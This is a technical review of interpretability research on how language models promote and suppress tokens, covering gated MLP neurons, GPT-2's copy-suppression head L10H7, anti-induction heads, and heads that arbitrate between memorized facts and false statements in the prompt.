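| 31.9634 | depletion | "again" | 5.12 (lowers it) | −3.48 (raises it) |
| 29.10900 | conditional depletion | "these" | 12.79 (raises it) | −2.18 (lowers it) |
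| 30.10972 | proportional change | "when" | 2.67 (lowers it) | −6.14 (raises it) |
| 29.4180 | orthogonal output | "there" | 14.41 (raises it) | −2.31 (lowers it) |

The enrichment neuron for "well" fires most strongly on "Oh", where the model already expects "well", and strengthens that prediction. Its two input vectors both detect "well" but are far from parallel, which makes the neuron more selective. Gerstner and Schütze call this arrangement "double checking". For example, if w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1), the vector (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so both detect it. The neuron responds strongly and positively only when both coordinates are positive, which covers a quarter of the plane. If both input vectors were (1, 0), it would respond on half of the plane.

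Depletion can raise a word's score, as the conditional depletion neuron 29.10900 shows. Its gate opens when the residual stream points toward words like "today" and "nowadays" and away from "these". Its w_in also detects the absence of "these". The neuron weakens that negative component, which raises the score of "these". This makes sense where "these days" could follow, although in the strongest example the text continued with a period.

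Neuron 31.9634 is the hardest to interpret. Its gate detects evidence against "again", while w_in detects evidence for it. When the stream contains some of both, the activation is positive and the neuron lowers "again". This often happens where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", so the neuron may help to rule out a similar but wrong word. Although this depletion neuron usually works against "again", it strengthens the word in two cases. When the stream contains only evidence against "again", x_in is negative and the neuron raises "again". When "again" is weakly present, as after "once", x_gate is slightly negative, which makes Swish negative and raises "again" further.

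These are interpretations of a few neurons that Gerstner and Schütze expected to be clear, and they acknowledge that less interpretable neurons may behave differently.

### Why output weights alone can give the wrong label

Suppose that w_out has a dot product of −0.5 with the unembedding vector of every year token and close to zero with everything else. By the shape of its output effects, this is a suppression neuron. In a gated model, its actual effect depends on both inputs:

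| x_gate | x_in | Swish(x_gate) | Activation | Effect on year logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 | −1.32 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 | +1.32 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.27 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −0.27 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

With the gate open, the neuron can raise years as strongly as it can lower them. In GPT-2, where activations never fall below about −0.17, the same output vector could raise years by at most 0.085, and in OPT it could not raise them at all.

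The small reversals that come from a negative gate can matter too. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set only the negative inputs to the activation function to zero in a small group of neurons. The models then did much worse on grammar tests, but doing the same to many more neurons outside this group left grammar largely intact. This shows that models use these negative inputs, but not that they use them to promote or suppress particular tokens.

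Reversals with an open gate appear to be common. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally frequent in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and that nearly all of them occur with a positive gate. They treat each neuron as two units with opposite outputs. When the gate is wide open, Swish(x_gate) is close to x_gate, and the activation is approximately

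x_gate × x_in = [(x_gate + x_in)² − (x_gate − x_in)²] / 4

The neuron therefore responds positively to the direction w_gate + w_in and negatively to w_gate − w_in. Activations of one sign may suppress year tokens in some contexts, while activations of the other sign promote them in different contexts.

The split is even overall, but individual neurons can be uneven. In five of the six OLMo-7B neurons, the strongest activation in one direction is more than twice as large as in the other. A single label may fit many such neurons, but w_out alone doesn't show which.

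Gerstner and Schütze tried to infer the usual sign from the angle between the two input vectors. If w_gate and w_in point in similar directions, a stream that opens the gate will tend to make x_in positive as well. For streams pointing in random directions,

P(x_in > 0 when x_gate > 0) = 1/2 + arcsin(cos(w_gate, w_in)) / π

A cosine of 0.5 gives 67%, which is a weak guide, and a cosine near zero is no guide. Real streams aren't random, so even a large cosine can mislead. The formula predicts that the "again" neuron, with a cosine of −0.72, activates positively only 25% of the time, but Gerstner and Schütze were surprised at how often it did.

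They describe the method as not very trustworthy, and their example supports this. Neuron 29.4180 was the clearest suppression neuron they found by this method, yet its strongest activation, after "here or", promotes "there". Its input vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.03. Of the 410 OLMo-7B neurons the method labels as suppression neurons, 409 belong to the proportional change and orthogonal output classes, where the two input vectors are usually close to perpendicular and the inferred sign is least reliable.

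Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe separately when a neuron activates positively and when it activates negatively, rather than giving it a single label. They chose this over three other ways of combining the evidence after comparing the resulting descriptions. To label a gated neuron as promoting or suppressing, researchers would also need to record its activations on ordinary text and multiply each by w_out. Without that step, high kurtosis still shows which layers contain neurons that act on a small group of tokens. But in gated models, a count of suppression neurons based on the skew of w_out may include many that mostly promote those tokens.

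## Attention heads that suppress words already in the text

L10H7 attends to the right name in the indirect-object task and lowers its score, which looks like a defect. McDougall and colleagues studied the head's behavior on ordinary text by running GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, an open replication of the web pages in the model's training data. They concluded that the head mostly does what they named copy suppression, which means it lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict that token and it has already occurred in the text.

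### The rule in three steps

In "All's fair in love and", the rule works as follows:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word the text already contains.
2. At the last position, L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love".
3. The head adds a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers that word's logit.

When the researchers mean-ablated L10H7's direct effect on the logits, the model's average loss on web text rose by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Removing only the head's effects through later components raised the loss by 0.0016, so most of its benefit is direct. Up to half of that 0.0016 comes from its effect on L11H10, the other negative head. L11H10 also suppresses copies, and it suppresses a token less once L10H7 has lowered that token's logit.

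The average is small partly because the head matters in few places. The 5% of predictions that it helps most account for half of its total benefit. McDougall and colleagues sampled from this 5% and checked three conditions, one for each step:

- A token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, according to the logit lens.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
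- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

All three held in 80% of the sample. Typical cases look like this:

| Text so far | Token the head suppresses | Actual next word |
|---|---|---|
| "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | "Adobe" | "passwords" |
| "tourist area in Beijing. A university in" | "Beijing" | "Northeastern" |
| "successfully stopped cocaine and" | "cocaine" | "alcohol" |

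The 80% figure applies only to places where the head helped a lot. The first condition is also fairly easy to meet, since the ten most likely next tokens in a long text will often include one that has already occurred. Examining the head's weights is a stricter test because they cover the whole vocabulary.

### Which tokens the head lowers

To separate what L10H7 writes from where it attends, the researchers imagined that it attends to a single position and that this position holds information about a single token x. Multiplying the head's value and output matrices together gives one matrix, W_OV, and

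effect on the logit of y when the head attends to x = u_y · W_OV m_x

Here u_y is the unembedding vector of y, and m_x, which represents x, is the output of the model's first feed-forward block when it receives the embedding of x. This output represents x better than the embedding itself does, because GPT-2 Small hardly uses the original embedding after that block. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream at that point reduced the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

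The formula gives one number for every pair of tokens x and y. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the number for each x should be lowest when y is the same token. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten with the lowest numbers. By chance, this would happen for about 0.02% of tokens, since the vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. For 98.9% of tokens, the token itself is in the lowest 5%.

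In real text, a position holds information about more than one token, so McDougall and colleagues also checked the result on web text. They took all cases where L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.2% of these cases, that token was among the ten that the head's output from that position suppressed most.

Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "their". An earlier "of" is little reason to expect another, so these words should cause few copying errors for a head to correct. But the 84.7% is a share of vocabulary entries, each counted once, and function words make up far more of a text than of the vocabulary.

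The head also suppresses variants of the word it attends to. In 42% of the cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as a plural, another verb form or a different capitalization. After "prisons", for example, the head suppressed "prison". When it attended to "keley", a fragment of "Berkeley", it suppressed "Berkeley". Variants tend to have similar vectors, but the average cosine similarity between the two tokens' vectors was only 0.52, which the researchers consider too low to explain the whole effect. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" describes the head better.

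### Which tokens the head attends to

A head's attention weights come from scores that compare the current position with each earlier one. The current position supplies a query and each earlier position supplies a key. If x_D is the stream at the current position and x_S the stream at an earlier one,

score = x_D · W_QK x_S

and a softmax over positions turns the scores into weights. The researchers again used an idealized case. As the query they used u_y, which represents a stream that predicts y and contains nothing else:

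score for x when the model predicts y = u_y · W_QK m_x

For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token itself gets the highest score. A real GPT-2 prompt has at most 1,024 positions, so the predicted token's score is compared with far fewer others.

This result may have a trivial explanation. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a vector that stands for "the next token is love" resembles one that stands for "this token is love". L10H7 might just match similar vectors, and so would attend to earlier copies of the current token regardless of what the model predicted next.

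To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues put embeddings on both sides. They replaced the unembedding vector in the query with a representation of the current token like the one in the key. A head that simply matched tokens should do as well or better in this setup. They then ran the same comparison on L3H0, a head known to attend to earlier copies of the current token. The numbers below give the median rank of the matching token among all tokens in the vocabulary, where 1 is best:

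| Head | Query represents the predicted token | Query represents the current token |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 1 | about 78 |
| L3H0 | about 1,900 | 2 |

The two heads show opposite patterns, which is good evidence that L10H7 responds to predictions. A rank of 78 out of 50,000 is still high, so L10H7 may also weakly match the current token.

An experiment on the indirect-object task shows the same dependence in a running model. The name mover heads write the prediction "Mary" into the residual stream, and L10H7 and L11H10 normally attend more to "Mary" than to "John". In the input to these two heads, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' output with output from sentences about other people. The difference in attention between the two names shrank to 0.08 for L10H7 and to almost zero for L11H10. They also found that as they added more of one name mover's output to L10H7's query,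 the head's attention to "Mary" increased. Adding only the part along the unembedding vector of "Mary" also increased it.

This mechanism requires the suppressing head to come after the components that make the prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small list-sorting model whose suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head, so it cannot read the copying head's output or react to its mistakes. The two heads attend to the same tokens, much as in GPT-2, but the suppressing head seems to make a small, regular adjustment to what the copying head does. Similar attention patterns and negative outputs are therefore not enough to show that a head follows the three-step rule.

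### How much of the head's behavior the rule covers

The weight evidence shows that L10H7 can suppress copies, but the head might also do other things. To measure how much else it does, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except copy suppression and checked how much the model's predictions changed. Their method, copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), has two parts.

The first restricts what the head writes. If r_S is the vector that the head adds from an earlier token S, and û_S is the unembedding vector of S scaled to length 1, the ablation keeps only

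min(0, r_S · û_S) × û_S

This keeps the part of the vector that lowers S and deletes the rest, including any part that raises S.

The second part restricts which tokens the head can act on. The researchers ranked the earlier tokens by how strongly the model predicted each one just before L10H7, kept the vectors from the top 5%, and replaced the others with averages. In "All's fair in love and", they kept only the part of the vector from "love" that suppresses "love", and the vector from "fair" was probably replaced with an average.

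They measured the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For original probabilities π and probabilities π′ after an ablation,

D = Σ_i π_i × ln(π_i / π′_i)

D is zero if the predictions are identical. The researchers averaged it over web text for CSPA and for an ordinary mean ablation (MA) of the head's direct effect, and defined

share explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

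If mean ablation changed the predictions by 0.100 and CSPA changed them by 0.023, the share would be 77%. The actual share was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

| What the ablation keeps | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression only (both restrictions) | divergence | 76.9% |
| Restriction on what the head writes | divergence | 81.1% |
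| Restriction on which tokens it acts on | divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | average size of the change in loss | 45% |

Restricting what the head writes removes more of its effect than restricting which tokens it acts on. The suppression of related words may be part of the reason, because CSPA keeps the effect of "prisons" on "prison" only to the extent that their unembedding vectors overlap.

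The last two rows differ because increases and decreases in loss can cancel in an average, while both add to the size of the change. Divergence also gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If the next word has a probability of 0.1%, for example, a modest change in its logit alters the loss but hardly affects the distribution. CSPA discards many such changes because it keeps only tokens that the model already predicts. The 45% therefore suggests that L10H7 has many effects on individual words that CSPA discards, although they matter little for the model's average performance.

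McDougall and colleagues also recovered more than 50% of the divergence for many other heads in the last three layers when they applied the same ablations to them. L10H7 had the highest share, which supports the rule, but the 76.9% figure would be stronger evidence if unrelated heads scored near zero.

### What the idealized head leaves out

CSPA filters the head's output but does not recompute its attention. It therefore shows that the head acts mainly on predicted tokens, but not which information in the residual stream makes the head attend to them. In the idealized case, that information is the unembedding vector of the predicted token.

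The researchers tested this by recalculating L10H7's attention to each earlier token using only the part of the query along that token's unembedding vector. They left the head's output unrestricted. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect, compared with 95.2% for the filter on tokens. They then included the vectors of related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which raised the share to 61%.

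Something else in the query must therefore guide the head's attention, but McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents. On the indirect-object task, this other part mattered slightly more than the part along the correct name's unembedding vector, and both came from the name movers. On web text, the two parts tended to matter in the same places, which the researchers take as a sign that the unexplained part also serves copy suppression. The improved version still failed badly in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalized word, so names may need an additional explanation.

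Attention to the most important tokens averaged 0.21. It fell by a median of 0.09 when the researchers reduced each key to its component along the token's idealized vector. The drop was 0.06 when they used a representation that included what the model computes about a token from that token alone.

Under this rule, a repeated "Adobe" is a candidate for suppression, but McDougall and colleagues do not explain precisely when L10H7 suppresses such a word in a given text or how strongly.

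### Anti-induction heads

Copy suppression may also explain a type of head that researchers found separately. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, an induction head attends to "Curie" and raises its score. In general, it completes the pattern A B … A with B. To find the earlier B, it relies on a head in a previous layer, which copies information about each token to the next position.

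Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where phrases memorized in training cannot help. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and it must raise the score of the token it attends to. In their larger models, they also noticed a few heads that attend in the same way but lower the attended token's score. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads.

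Such a head can oppose the continuation of a repeated sequence without recognizing the sequence. Once the induction heads have predicted B, a copy-suppressing head will attend to the earlier B because it is the predicted token. A head that did recognize the sequence would show the same attention pattern on this test.

McDougall and colleagues scored attention heads from several model families by how much each head directly suppressed the correct token in indirect-object sentences and in repeated random sequences. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores correlated strongly. They also report that L10H7 ranked first on both.

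The correlation fits the idea of a single rule, but it excludes heads that lower the correct token on only one task. When the researchers replaced the indirect-object score with suppression on web text, they found some heads that suppressed copies without anti-induction and others that did the reverse. The rule is therefore well supported for L10H7, but some other anti-induction heads may work differently. A more direct test would replace the induction heads' output, as the researchers did with the name movers, and check whether the suppressing head still attended to B.

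### Why the head looks like a different fault on each task

L10H7 does the same thing in each of these settings. What differs is whether the predicted copy is correct:

| Text | Earlier layers predict | Next token | How the head appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object sentence | "Mary" | "Mary" | a head that opposes the right name |
| Repeated random sequence | the token that came next last time | the same token | a head that opposes repeated patterns |
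| "Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | "Adobe" | "passwords" | a head that corrects a mistake |

In the first two tests, the correct answer is always a token that already appears in the prompt and that the rest of the model tends to predict. A head that suppresses such tokens will therefore hurt the model's performance almost every time. A researcher who saw only one of these tests could easily conclude that the head has a mechanism specifically for names or for repeated sequences.

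The training penalty shows why such a head can still be useful. Suppose the model gives a token the probability p, the head lowers its logit by δ, and the token actually comes next in a fraction q of such cases. The average change in the penalty is

q × δ + ln(1 − p + p × e^(−δ))

The first term is the added penalty when the copied word is correct, and the second, which is negative, is the reduction from moving probability to other tokens. In the "love and war" example, p was 57% and δ was 1.5, so the average penalty changes by 1.5q − 0.58. The head reduces the average penalty if the copied word comes next less than 39% of the time. If it comes next 20% of the time, the average penalty falls by 0.28.

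On real web text, McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 made the model's prediction worse almost as often as it improved it, although it helped on average. Most heads in the last three layers directly harm more than a quarter of predictions, and L9H5 harms the majority while still reducing the average loss. Testing a head only on sentences where it does harm can therefore make a useful head look harmful.

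A head can also help on the indirect-object task by suppressing the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, describe a head in Pythia models that suppresses the repeated name ("John" in the earlier example) and develops later in training than the heads that copy that name. A label such as "anti-task" therefore depends on which token the test counts as correct. To identify the rule behind a head's suppression, researchers need to vary what the model predicts and check whether the head's attention changes accordingly.

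## Factual recall when the context contradicts what the model learned

L10H7 suppresses the right answer in the indirect-object task because that answer already appears in the text. If the text contains a false answer, the same behavior can help a model give the true one. Researchers have studied this case by giving a model a false fact and then asking for that fact again. The model can either copy the false answer or recall the true one from training.

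### Recall without a contradiction

*Summing Up the Facts* describes how Pythia-2.8B completes 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Four kinds of component raise the score of the right answer:

- Subject heads attend to "The Colosseum" and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "is in the country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject.
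- Mixed heads attend to both parts of the prompt and do both things.
- Feed-forward layers at the last position raise many countries and do not favor the right one.

Subject heads act even when the prompt asks for something else. One of them raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

To sort the heads, the study splits each head's direct logit attribution by the position that the head reads from. A subject head adds more than ten times as much to the right answer from the subject as from the relation, a relation head does the reverse, and mixed heads fall in between. The study calls the overall process additive, because several different contributions coincide only on the right answer. With invented numbers, and only three possible answers:

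| Effect on the logit | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Either group alone would give "Italy" a probability of 47%, and together they give it 79%. In this example the model makes "Italy" more likely than "Rome" or "Spain" without lowering the logit of either.

The real model contains components that lower the right answer's logit, but the study gives little information about them. It attributes 18% of that logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to feed-forward layers. This breakdown leaves out "several negatively suppressive components", whose names and effect sizes the study doesn't give. Since the four percentages add up to about 100% without these components, they seem to be shares of the total increase in the logit, before suppression, rather than of its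 final value. For instance, if the raising components added 12 and the suppressing ones subtracted 2, the subject heads' 18% would be a share of the 12.

These suppressing components may not be copy-suppressing heads like L10H7. The researchers tried to avoid prompts that already contain the answer, such as one asking for the city of the Sydney Opera House, so a head that needs an earlier copy of the answer would have little to attend to. (Questions with several correct answers are a different case, because the model then has to avoid the ones it has already given.)

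### A false capital in the prompt

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts that state a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital. Pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B gave the memorized answer ("Warsaw") 43% of the time and the answer from the prompt ("London") 26% of the time.

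How well a model has learned a fact affects whether it gives that fact when the context contradicts it. The more often a country's name occurred in the training text, the more often the models gave its real capital. Larger models also gave the real capital more often, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

The researchers then looked for individual heads that push toward one answer or the other. They measured the direct effect of each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B on the logit difference between the two cities. They tested the strongest candidates on 200 prompts by multiplying a head's value vectors, and therefore its output, by a factor α. They identified a "memory head", L15H7, and an "in-context head" in layer 19.

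Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers copied from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of memorized answers to 4%. Scaling the same head up raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that recall also depends on the feed-forward layers, so changing an attention head may not be enough to strengthen recall.

The 86.2% overstates what the head normally contributes. Suppose L15H7 normally shifts the logit difference by 1 toward "Warsaw". Removing the head would change the difference by 1, while multiplying its output by −0.7 changes it by 1.7, because the head then shifts the difference by 0.7 toward "London".

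The logit difference also leaves open whether L15H7 raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights with a singular value decomposition, which writes the combined value and output matrix as a sum:

W_OV = Σ_i σ_i × (output direction i) × (input direction i)ᵀ

Each σ_i is a positive strength. When the researchers passed the strongest output directions through the unembedding, they got many geographical words. They concluded that the head promotes geographical information and does not track truth in general. The words indicate the head's subject matter, but not whether the head promotes or suppresses them. Flipping the signs of both directions in a term leaves the matrix unchanged, so the head raises a group of words on some inputs and can lower it on others.

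Results on CounterFact support the conclusion about subject matter. This dataset contains true statements from many fields, each with a plausible false alternative. With the same scaling, memorized and copied answers both became less common, and invalid answers became more common. L15H7 therefore does not switch the model between memorized and copied answers in general.

### L10H7 and L11H10 against a false statement

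*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used CounterFact throughout. Its prompts state a false fact and then repeat the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the true answer is "Apple". GPT-2 Small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

For each component they calculated

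Δ = effect on the logit of the false word − effect on the logit of the true word

A component with a negative Δ suppresses the false word relative to the true one. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10) have especially large positive values. L10H7 accounts for 33% of the negative total and L11H10 for another 37%. Wang and colleagues had named these two heads negative name movers.

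Ortu and colleagues also measured the heads' effects on the two logits separately. Both heads attend mainly to the false word, and on average L10H7 lowers its logit by 1.13 and L11H10 by 1.05, more than any other heads in the model. Neither head especially promotes the true word, since both add less to its logit than the average for their layers. Copy suppression would produce this pattern, because other heads have already predicted "Google" by layer 10.

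Ablating both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so the heads account for most of the few true answers the model gives. Although they supply 70% of the negative contributions, they change the outcome in only about 3.5% of prompts, because the positive contributions are usually larger and the model still gives the false word.

The researchers also strengthened both heads by multiplying the attention from the last position to the false word by 5, leaving the other attention weights unchanged. This raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change in three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised it from 30% to about 50%.

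Multiplying the attention by five is a drastic change for GPT-2. If the two heads' whole effect on the false word comes from that position, the change lowers the word's logit by a further 4 × (1.13 + 1.05) = 8.7. It also makes each head's attention weights add up to more than one, which never happens in an unmodified model. The experiment shows that lowering the false word's logit can be enough to make the model predict the true word, but the ablation is better evidence of what the heads ordinarily do.

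### Support for facts or suppression of copies

The two heads favor true answers on these prompts, and Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, compared two explanations for this. The heads might suppress words that the model treats as false answers, or they might suppress any word that the model is about to copy, whether true or false.

Both explanations predict that strengthening the heads will help the model give the true answer when the prompt contains a false statement. To distinguish between them, the researchers replaced the false word with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should then reduce the number of true answers if they suppress copied words, but make little difference if they suppress falsehoods.

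The share of true answers fell steadily as the researchers increased the heads' attention to the true word. In GPT-2 Small, it was below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times. In Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70% at ten times, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also". Campregher and colleagues concluded that the heads are more likely to suppress copies in general.

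The drop in this test shows that the heads attend to the true word to some degree, but not that they suppress it as strongly as a false one. If a head lowers whatever it attends to, multiplying its attention to a word will lower that word further, so a head that lowered false words by 1.5 and true words by 0.5 could also have produced the drop. Comparing the unmodified heads' effects on the two kinds of prompt would be more informative.

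McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 suppresses repeated words in web text even when no factual recall is involved, which also supports the copying explanation for this head. There is no comparable analysis of the heads in Pythia-6.9B, so the conclusion is less certain for them.

In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer is part of the subject's name, as "Nintendo" is in "Nintendo DS Lite". Campregher and colleagues separated these prompts from the rest and multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word in each prompt by ten. GPT-2 then gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts where the subject's name contained it, but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer.

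The researchers increased the copy-suppressing heads' attention only to the false word, so other heads could still copy "Nintendo" from the subject of the prompt. Some of the apparent recall in GPT-2 is therefore copying from elsewhere in the prompt. The gap between prompts that contained the true answer and prompts that did not was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B. Strengthening the heads in that model raised true answers from about 30% to about 40% in the latter group.

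Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a related problem in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model completes correctly when the prompt contains no false statement. GPT-2 Small gave the right completion for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B for 9,137. Dotsinski and colleagues built cleaner sets, keeping prompts where the model knew the fact and, after the false statement, gave either the true or the false answer. They then repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with fivefold attention. (They call this change an ablation, although it strengthens the heads.)

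They also wrote a version that asks a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, instead of repeating the sentence. The counts for the two versions are:

| GPT-2 Small | True answers | False answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence, unmodified | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence, heads strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question, unmodified | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
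| Question, heads strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The effect that Ortu and colleagues reported holds up on the cleaner data, where true answers rise from 5% to 45% of the repeated sentences. But with the question, strengthening the heads removed 1,996 false answers and added only 593 true ones. The other 1,403 became answers that were neither true nor false. Heads that recalled the fact would have turned more of the false answers into true ones. Dotsinski and colleagues give the share of true answers in the last row as 94%, but they count only the answers that were either true or false. The share among all answers is 64%.

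Asking a question also raised the share of true answers to about half without any change to the heads, so the repeated sentence itself must account for much of the model's tendency to give the false word. Campregher and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave the two sentences different structures. With the original wording, GPT-2 gave 412 true answers in 10,000 prompts. It gave 2,186 when they split the first sentence in two ("Consider" followed by the subject, then a sentence starting with "It").

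### Differences between topics and between models

More than half of the GPT-2 prompts concern cars or electronics, and most of those ask which company makes a product. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original prompts by topic and found that strengthening attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 made true answers the majority only for cars, electronics, and internet and telecommunications. Product names that contain the company's name may explain much of the difference between topics, but the researchers did not separate this effect from that of the topic.

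Campregher and colleagues instead measured each head's normal contribution by topic. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 both favor the true answer in every category, but how strongly depends on the type of answer. The type of subject has much less effect. This comparison used equal samples of only 124 prompts each.

Heads in Pythia-6.9B differ more:

- L20H18 works strongly against the false word when the answer is a place or a language, but hardly at all when it is an organization. Its weights also relate mostly to places and languages.
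- L24H5 favors the false answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language.

L24H5 has a mean Δ of only 0.03 over all topics, but the standard deviation across prompts is 0.78. On a single prompt it can therefore matter nearly as much as L10H7 does in GPT-2, yet a search based on averages would miss it.

The true-statement test supports "general copy suppression" only in the sense that the suppression does not depend on whether a word is true. It does not support the claim that suppression covers every topic equally. L10H7 comes close to covering every topic, since its weights suppress most of the vocabulary. L20H18 seems to have a narrower range, and L24H5 fits neither explanation, because its effect changes direction with the type of answer.

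Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialized as models grow, but their evidence is thin. It comes from one small model and one large model from different families, tested on different prompts. The researchers themselves call for a comparison of several sizes within one family.

Dotsinski and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that its heads were much less specialized than those in the two older models. One head, L27H20, clearly favored the false word, while support for the true word was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20 or strengthening fivefold the two heads that most strongly supported the true word only raised the share of true answers from 15% to at most 22%.

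The researchers suggest that the result may be weak because Llama distributes the work over more heads, or because direct readings through the unembedding miss what its earlier layers do. The topic differences in Pythia-6.9B suggest a third possibility, that each Llama head handles only a few kinds of answer and so looks weak in an average over the whole dataset. Sorting Llama's prompts by answer type before ranking the heads would test this.

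### Heads whose effect depends on the kind of contradiction

The false statements so far were all single sentences. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) also used whole paragraphs that argue coherently for a false answer, which models are more likely to follow. On six sets of facts, Gemma-2b gave the true answer 78.1% of the time without a false statement, 11.3% after a false sentence and 0.2% after a false paragraph.

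On questions about capitals, the researchers zero-ablated each head and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They then took the four heads whose removal most increased the false answer's probability after a single false sentence, and checked what the same heads did after a paragraph:

| Head removed | False answer, after a sentence | True answer, after a sentence | False answer, after a paragraph | True answer, after a paragraph |
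|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When the context is a single sentence, all four heads work against the false answer, since removing them makes it more likely. Li and colleagues nevertheless call them "context heads". When the context is a paragraph, L9H3 and L13H5 instead work against the true answer, and removing either one makes that answer more likely. Labels such as "memory head" and "context head" therefore apply only to the kind of prompt researchers used to assign them.

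In the GPT-2 experiment, Ortu and colleagues calculated what each head adds directly to the two logits. Li and colleagues instead measured the total effect of removing a head, including everything that changes in later layers. L9H3 may affect the two answers only through later heads that use its output. The reversal is good evidence that a head's role can change, but it does not show that any of these heads suppresses a word.

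The effects of removing individual heads do not simply add up. Li and colleagues ranked the heads whose removal made the true answer more likely, then removed several at once. After a false paragraph, the true answer's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 when they removed the top head and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but only to 0.14 when they removed the top ten. The researchers attribute this to early heads affecting later ones, since removing an early head changes the input to later heads and therefore how they behave.

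Their own method, JuICE, works around both problems. It selects heads that have a consistent effect when scaled, whether or not the context contains a false statement. It then runs the model twice, saving the heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. When the heads were chosen using only questions about capitals, Gemma-2b's accuracy after a false paragraph rose from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over subjects that included athletes, authors and companies. So the effect of some heads, or at least some combinations of heads, carries over between topics, unlike that of the memory head Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B.

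Li and colleagues also use a toy model to explain how one head can serve both memory and context. The model has two layers with one head each. As in the induction mechanism, the first head enables the second to find the word to copy from the context. The second head can also attend to the subject of a fact and output the stored answer. When a prompt contains both a word to copy and such a subject, the model gives the true fact if

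exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and otherwise copies from the context. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the word in the context and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the copied word and the stored fact. With C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2, for example, the two sides are 7.4 and 5.4, so the model copies. If C₄ rises to 3, the right side becomes 8.2 and the model gives the fact.

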